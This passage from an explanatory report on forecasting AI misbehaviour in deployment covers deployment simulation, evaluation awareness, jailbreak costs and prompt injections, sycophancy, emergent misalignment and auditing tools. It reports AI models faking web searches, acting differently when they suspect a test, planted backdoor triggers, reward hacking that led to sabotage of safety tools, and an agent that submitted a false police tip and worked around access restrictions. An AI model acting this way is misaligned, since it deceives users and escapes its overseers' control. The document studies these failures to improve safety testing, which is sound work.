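The third step includes an audit because a new model can misbehave in ways that no earlier model did. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI reported that this "calculator hacking" made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release, and traced it to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

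Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5, and concluded that their automated audit would have caught the new behaviour before release. So old conversations can bring out misbehaviour that the old model never showed. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the check was retrospective.

Calculator hacking was also the behaviour the simulation predicted worst. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

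### Simulation error and prompt shift

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on its own real conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{\text{new}}$ its simulated rate on its own, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate observed in use. The error of the forecast is then

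$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{real}}}.$$

The ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{new}}$ measures the shift in prompts, because the model and the simulation are the same in both runs. The ratio $r_{\text{new}}/r_{\text{real}}$ measures simulation error, because the conversations are the same.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the live product. They have since fixed this software.

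This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will send. But the GPT-5 models were similar products released a few months apart. A model with a major new feature could change people's messages much more, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about such a case. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models, so the researchers suggest using the most recent traffic.

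By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing forecasts from this method at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold, which doesn't include prompt shift. It also explains that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. This was the method's fifth step, which outsiders rely on to check a forecast.

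OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 simulated responses could easily contain no examples, but a product that handles 100 million messages a day would produce 500 daily. Rare-event methods such as importance sampling might lower this limit, but they can't reveal failures that depend on a feature the old model didn't have.

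### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside auditors can't see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in it got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

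*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in deployment. When the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see either, the average error in predicted misconduct rates rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as false claims of finished work, than in the others. WildChat contains little agent work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

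Agents, which are models that act through tools such as browsers and code editors, are harder to simulate even with private logs. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the tools' responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

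They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the simulator had them all. A rate of 50% would mean that this judge couldn't tell the two apart, although another judge, or the tested model itself, might still be able to.

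OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 54,218 internal coding tasks Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the comparison mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

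### When the model recognizes a test

A test with realistic prompts can still mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently as a result. Evaluation awareness covers both a model's ability to recognise a test and its reasoning about being in one. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends), and for any mention of how someone might grade or monitor it.

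| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations had few of these clues, and the model treated them much like real conversations.

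To see how awareness distorts an estimate, let $a$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognizes, $v_1$ its violation rate on those and $v_0$ its rate on the rest. If recognition has nothing to do with how difficult a prompt is, the test measures

$$a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_0,$$

while the rate in use, where the model rarely suspects a test, is close to $v_0$. If the invented assistant had a rate of 2% when unsuspecting and 0.5% when suspicious, and recognized 40% of the prompts, the test would show 1.4%. Clean results suffer more. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of the prompts and behaves perfectly on those. A thousand clean responses then contain only about ten that reveal anything about its behaviour in use, and the 95% upper bound rises from 0.3% to 26%.

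It is less clear whether real models behave this way. *SayDo*, a November 2026 test of models that control robots, found that the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The other two open models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. But *SayDo* also describes an episode in which a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. The episodes where models seemed to suspect a test may also differ from the others in ways that affect safety, so the gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the models more careful.

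*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from experiments that add or remove a model's stated reasoning about being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert rule-breaking. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the test, so a developer can't use a correction factor from someone else's study.

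Discarding responses in which a model mentions being tested does not fully solve the problem, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learned in training about evaluations can make it act more safely even when its reasoning never refers to them. Counts of stated awareness also combine different suspicions, such as that someone is checking the model's word count or whether it follows safety rules. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) points out that the total can change while the number of safety-related suspicions stays the same.

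The newest results suggest that models' awareness of being tested is becoming a bigger obstacle. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Awareness also increased in deployment simulation, where Astra showed signs of it in 9.6% of coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this doesn't account for unvoiced suspicion.

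A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It often suspected that the environment was simulated, and if it attacked only when that suspicion was correct, the test overstates what it would do to real systems. The institute doesn't think such suspicions safely excuse the behaviour, because models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before overstepping their limits.

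### Attackers who adapt

Reweighting and deployment simulation both assume that the distribution of inputs in deployment doesn't depend on the new model's weaknesses. This assumption fails for attackers, who try different approaches until one works and then keep using it. Suppose a model resists 99 of 100 known attacks. A test that uses each attack once gives a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works may succeed nearly every time. If the developer blocks that attack, attackers will look for another. Their success rate depends on their skill, their persistence and the developer's latest fix, so there is no fixed rate for a test to estimate.

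The developer can instead report how an attacker's chance of success grows with effort. In its tests with attackers that adapt during a conversation, OpenAI counts Astra as successful against $n$ attempts only if it resists all $n$. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from this set of known attacks, and an attacker who developed new ones for Astra might do better.

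Testers can also report how much effort a first successful attack takes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI used an automated toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined this as a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested and $24 for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

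These prices are more useful for comparing models, which all faced the same attacks, than as forecasts. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also states that the $14,000 figure is not a certificate of safety. Failed attacks give only a loose statistical bound, because each campaign counts as one trial. If five independent teams of similar skill each spent $14,000 and failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed would still be 45%.

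Once an attacker posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it without repeating the work of finding it. Any published estimate of the effort needed to break the model is then out of date until the developer blocks that attack and measures again.

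## How harms arise outside the tested categories

Even a perfect forecast of the violation rate in deployment would miss some harms. The rate is an average of $h(x,y)$, the verdict on one prompt and one response under a written policy. It leaves out harms from behaviour that the policy has no rule against. It also leaves out harms for which no single prompt and response contains the evidence. These arise through a different channel, or route from a model's behaviour to harm, such as a long conversation, an action on a website or the sum of many small effects.

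### A behaviour that no test tracked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Other automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Staff also tried the model by hand, and OpenAI ran an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's. The automated results generally looked good,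 and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged the behavior and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

The A/B test may have made sycophancy look like an improvement, because people often like being agreed with and can rate a more sycophantic model higher. A larger test would then only have strengthened the case for release. OpenAI suspects that similar feedback helped cause the sycophancy, because the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

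Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and released it. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative.

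OpenAI had assumed that a model had no other serious faults if it passed the blocking tests and pleased its users. The company had already named the fault that this assumption missed, but had not built a test for it.

### Harm that builds over a conversation

OpenAI's standard tests had long covered suicide and self-harm. In August 2025, after several cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, then many messages later give an answer that broke the safeguards.

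A small increase in the risk per reply can greatly increase the risk over a whole conversation. Suppose each of the first 20 replies has a 0.1% chance of breaking the policy, each later reply has a 1% chance, and violations are independent. A tester who measured only early replies would expect 9.5% of 100-reply conversations to contain a violation, but the true figure would be 56%. The tester underestimated the risk by assuming that later replies are as safe as early ones.

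Emotional reliance is even harder to test for. OpenAI is concerned about people who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, but a judge who reads one reply can't see whether the user has stopped answering friends' calls.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often such conversations occur. The last column of the table shows how many such messages a developer would expect in a random sample the size of the invented test.

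| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected in 12,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1.2 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 6 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3.6 |

In the second row, the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Of 500 million weekly users, 0.15% is 750,000 people, but a random sample of 12,000 messages would contain only a handful of relevant ones.

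The estimates are rough, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the cases are this rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and that the groups overlap. The percentages also describe only the users' state. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and the figures don't show how many it helped or hurt.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how two versions of GPT-5 scored on emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, which OpenAI added to its standard tests for future models. The version released in August avoided disallowed content in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases, compared with 65% to 93% in the 11 categories that OpenAI already tested. The October version scored 98% and 93% on the two new tests.

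The gap between old and new categories partly results from how OpenAI chose the cases. It built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low and don't reflect ordinary use. The October scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad behaviour to teach the model and to track its performance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, which is a real improvement, though they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

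The first additions still left out warning signs spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how, by May 2026, the company had tests for risk that becomes clear only over time and had begun giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations that raised a serious safety concern. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over separate conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 60%, and the second would leave four times as many unsafe responses. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not slow-growing dependence.

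### Actions instead of text

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. During an automated test, it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to the police and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe a perpetrator.

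According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had tried to prevent harmful actions by instructing Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out sending forms. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of harm categories, covers only what its author thought of.

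A judge that rates text would probably have passed the tip, because as a chat reply it is a bland paragraph that breaks no rule on violence, hate or privacy. It became a false report because the model sent it to the police. Testers who rely on a violation rate for text assume that a person will read each response and decide what to do with it, but an agent's output takes effect as soon as the agent acts.

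Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

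Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic describes most of these as "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

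Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and rated these cases as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. In its study of those earlier incidents, it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Because the tests themselves could harm the public, Anthropic responded to the October findings by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

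### People outside the conversation

User satisfaction is not evidence that a model is safe when the harm falls on someone else. On 29 December 2025, the social network X launched a feature that let people edit images with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and many shared the results on X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images by 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. South West Londoner quotes the group as saying it reviewed a representative sample by hand. Holyrood reports that 101 of the 20,000 images in the sample were sexualized images of children. Each sampled image therefore represents about 228, which implies a total of roughly 4.5 million images, about two-thirds of them sexualized. If the sample was random, the 95%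 interval for the number showing children runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the lower figure is more than 1,700 a day.

The problem became public because people could see the pictures. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. In February, Ofcom also set out the limits of how Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots.

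It isn't clear how thoroughly anyone had assessed the risk in advance. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that one of Ofcom's questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. AILUMINATE includes both child sexual exploitation and sexual content as categories, but it consists of text prompts. A model can refuse to write a sexual story about a child and still edit a child's photograph to make it sexual.

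For images of adults, whether an edit is a violation can also depend on consent. A swimwear edit may be harmless if the person pictured asked for it, and abusive if a stranger did. The request and the picture can be identical in both cases, so no judge can compute $h(x,y)$ correctly from them alone. The developer must either get evidence of consent or refuse all such edits, as X eventually did.

### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

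Retraining a model to fix one category can change its behavior in others, so it is risky to retest only that category. An experiment on fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, shows this risk.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the relationship between people and AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better measure of how far the effect spread.

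Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Deceiving the user seems to matter, perhaps because the model learned to act like a malicious assistant in general.

Ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the change. The fine-tuned model still refused most directly harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. The researchers also made a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. About half of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned when the prompt included the phrase, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 when it didn't. A developer who didn't know the phrase could ask several hundred questions and probably see nothing wrong.

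Few developers would train on 6,000 examples of hidden sabotage, and the effect was weaker in the open models that the researchers tried. But a later experiment used training tasks much closer to those used for a real product. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained a model in coding environments that the company had used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. The paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reports that this behaviour arose when the model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, after the researchers had given it information about ways to cheat. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat tests, but some of the misbehaviour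 persisted when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chat would have thought the problem was solved.

The calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI traced to a faulty training reward, is a milder example from a released product. After a model is retrained on any one category, a clean test result in that category is evidence only about that category.

### Effects visible only in aggregate

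Several magazines closed their online submission forms after people sent in so many poor AI-generated stories that the editors couldn't keep up. Asking an assistant to write a short story is about as harmless as a request can be, and a judge could have read every one of those stories without finding a violation. The harm came from the number of stories and the editors' limited time.

Slightly skewed answers can add up in a similar way. Suppose 10 million people ask the invented assistant to compare two election candidates. Every answer is accurate and polite, but 52% lean towards candidate A and 48% towards candidate B. One reader in 20 switches their vote to the candidate that the answer favoured. Let $N$ be the number of readers, $s$ the share who switch and $q$ the share of answers that lean towards A. Candidate A's net gain is

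$$N s\,(2q-1) = 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.04 = 20{,}000 \text{ votes}.$$

Candidate B loses the same number, so the margin moves by 40,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The violation rate stays at zero. No single answer is harmful on its own, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to complain.

The numbers are invented, and the true share of people who change their votes after one answer may be far below 5%. The developer could still measure the skew, but would need about 4,900 independent answers on that one subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52–48 split with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. The test suite has more than twice that many prompts, but they concern 12 other subjects, and the judge labels each response separately without recording which way it leans. To find the skew, the developer would have to choose the subject, define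 "leaning" and compare the whole set of answers with a standard of balance.

### What incident records show

Six cases show that these failures happen, but not how common they are. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, taken from two public databases that people review by hand. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every human or technical failure that contributed.

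The researchers recorded 802 harms of 41 kinds. The table shows the six most common kinds and four rarer ones.

| Kind of harm | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Loss of intellectual property or rights over one's likeness | 69 |
| Spreading false beliefs | 68 |
| Loss of confidence or trust | 58 |
| Financial loss | 52 |
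| Overburdened submission or application systems | 26 |
| Loss of life | 5 |
| Over-reliance | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 |

Most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to use the system, such as the subject of a fake video. All but one of the political and economic harms affected society at large. In contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most harm fell on the person using the system. That study used language models to classify the reports, which may explain some of the difference, but generative AI also makes it unusually easy to produce material about other people.

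Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, failed guardrails to 13, and weakness against adversarial prompts to 19. Safety tests that measure refusals and jailbreaks target those last two failures, which together contributed to at most 32 incidents. Refusals still matter, but many malicious users had no guardrail to defeat. Every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind fake nude images was built on an open model, and a hosted assistant's refusal rate gives no information about what people can do with those models.

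The study can't establish what caused each harm. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was hurt, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one such case, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong.

### Where evaluations are missing

Fewer than half of the incidents, 219 of the 499, involved systems that produce text. Safety evaluations have focused much more heavily on text. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and found four for audio output and none for video.

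Those counts are out of date because developers have since added other kinds of test. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, for example, includes tests with image inputs. But the review's explanation of why text tests can't simply replace the others still applies. If a tester transcribes synthetic speech and runs the transcript through a text judge, a harmless sentence in a cloned voice will pass, even though the voice makes it an impersonation. Two harmless pieces of content can also be harmful in combination. The caption "these smell bad", which is fine under a picture of a skunk, may be harassment under a picture of a group of people.

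Rauh and colleagues also sorted the evaluations by how much context they considered. Most examined only a model's output, while others studied people using the system or measured effects on society. A developer who tests only outputs could miss emotional reliance, which requires studying users, and the harm from skewed election answers, which requires measuring effects on society. Fields such as psychology and economics already have methods for this, including following the same users for months or tracking a labour market over time, but these are too slow for a developer who wants to release a new model every few weeks.

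Coverage was narrow even within commonly tested subjects. The review found 95 evaluations of toxicity and of how models represent different groups, but 23% of these measured bias by checking which occupations a model associated with men and women. A model could do well on such tests and still treat people unfairly because of their age, religion or disability.

In a more recent review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that most tested only risks defined in advance, which suggests that the problem has persisted since the earlier counts. They found 33 benchmarks that searched for new forms of risks people already understood, and five that tested for problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety concerns. Only 72 of the 210 included a statement of which risks they left out, so readers of the other 138 have to work out the gaps themselves.

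### Whether most harm is already known

A developer could reply that these cases are exceptions, and that most harm still falls in categories people have already named. The incident study by Li and colleagues supports this, since 40 of the 41 kinds of harm it recorded were largely familiar from earlier research. The only new one was the overburdening of systems such as magazine submission forms, which accounted for 26 of the 802 recorded harms, or about 3%. The researchers started with a list that combined earlier taxonomies, which made familiar labels more likely, but they were free to add new ones.

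The reply is much weaker as a defence of any particular test. Researchers can know about a harm for years before a developer tests for it, as happened with sycophancy. None of AILUMINATE's 12 categories is about political manipulation or spreading false beliefs, which together make up about a fifth of the harms in the study. Even a listed category may be tested through the wrong channel, as with the Grok images.

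The databases also omit much of the harm that the reply would need to cover. Both define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it should be "sudden", so they rarely record harm that accumulates over months. Sensational cases such as fake videos of politicians are probably over-reported. People who use AI secretly at work or school have good reason not to report it, and companies have little incentive to publish the problems they find in testing. The finding that 97% of recorded harms were familiar therefore covers only harms that people noticed and reported, and the percentage among unrecorded harms is unknown.

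Over-reliance and addiction each appear once in the study, yet OpenAI's estimate implies that about 750,000 people show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. Even if only one in a thousand of them came to harm, that would be 750 people, more than all the incidents in the dataset.

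## Searching for untested harms and estimating what remains

A violation rate doesn't measure harms that the policy has no rule against, so finding them requires a separate search. The developer of the invented assistant can do this before release by examining what the model does outside the 12 categories. The developer can then estimate how much the search missed, but the estimate covers only the kinds of harm that the searchers could have recognized.

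### Red teams without a list

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail. Developers often tell the team which harms to look for, but a team can also start with only a description of what the system does. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, report that OpenAI often gives outside testers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a failure that a judge reading transcripts would have missed.

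The developer also has to choose which version of the model to give testers. Testing the model early, without its safeguards, can help testers discover new risks. If they wait for the finished product, users may find a problem before they do.

A red team that finds nothing provides weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that results vary with the team's members, instructions, tools and number of attempts. Some developers have not committed to this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 10% for open-ended red teaming by third parties. The framework praised the company's network of outside experts but did not clearly commit to a process for finding new areas of risk.

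### What automated audits find and miss

A model can hold far more test conversations than a human team. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model audits another. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

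Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Several models, acting as agents inside fictional organizations, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Few lists of harm categories would include this behaviour, but an agent that leaks a company's files over a misunderstanding could do real damage. Anthropic acknowledges that 111 instructions are too few to explore many unusual cases, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more.

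Researchers measure what such tools miss by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the tool detects the behaviour. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent built for broad red teaming found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review many transcripts. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent had trouble finding subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion and deliberately weak research work, and behaviours that were hard to trigger.

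Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger experiment. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. Giving the agent summaries of Petri transcripts lowered this slightly but changed which behaviours it found:

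| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Agents with the summaries asked the model far fewer questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up on Petri's suggestions. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

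Agents sometimes failed even when they already had the evidence. One model grew wildly more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery and guessed wrong.

These success rates limit what a clean audit can show. Suppose an audit detects 58% of models with a hidden behaviour and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model has such a behaviour fall by a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4. At a detection rate of 22.2%, the factor is only about 1.3. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, the narrow training used to plant a behaviour can leave unusually clear traces.

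Capable models also notice when an audit is artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code, which raised their measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started each audit partway through a real coding session. In 900 audits, models said they suspected a test no more often than they did in the original sessions. Of the three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat a diagnostic question as an order to change something.

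Lim and Neo's auditor steers each session towards a behaviour the researchers chose in advance, so it is better at confirming a suspicion than at finding something nobody suspected. The open audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation is less restricted, because ordinary users chose the topics.

### Harmful, but in no category

Searching widely is no use if the judge cannot record harms outside the listed categories, as happened with the Singapore ordering agent. The developer of the invented assistant should therefore let its judge answer "harmful, but in no category" and ask it to describe the harm briefly. People then read the responses marked this way, group them by kind of harm and decide which kinds to add to the list.

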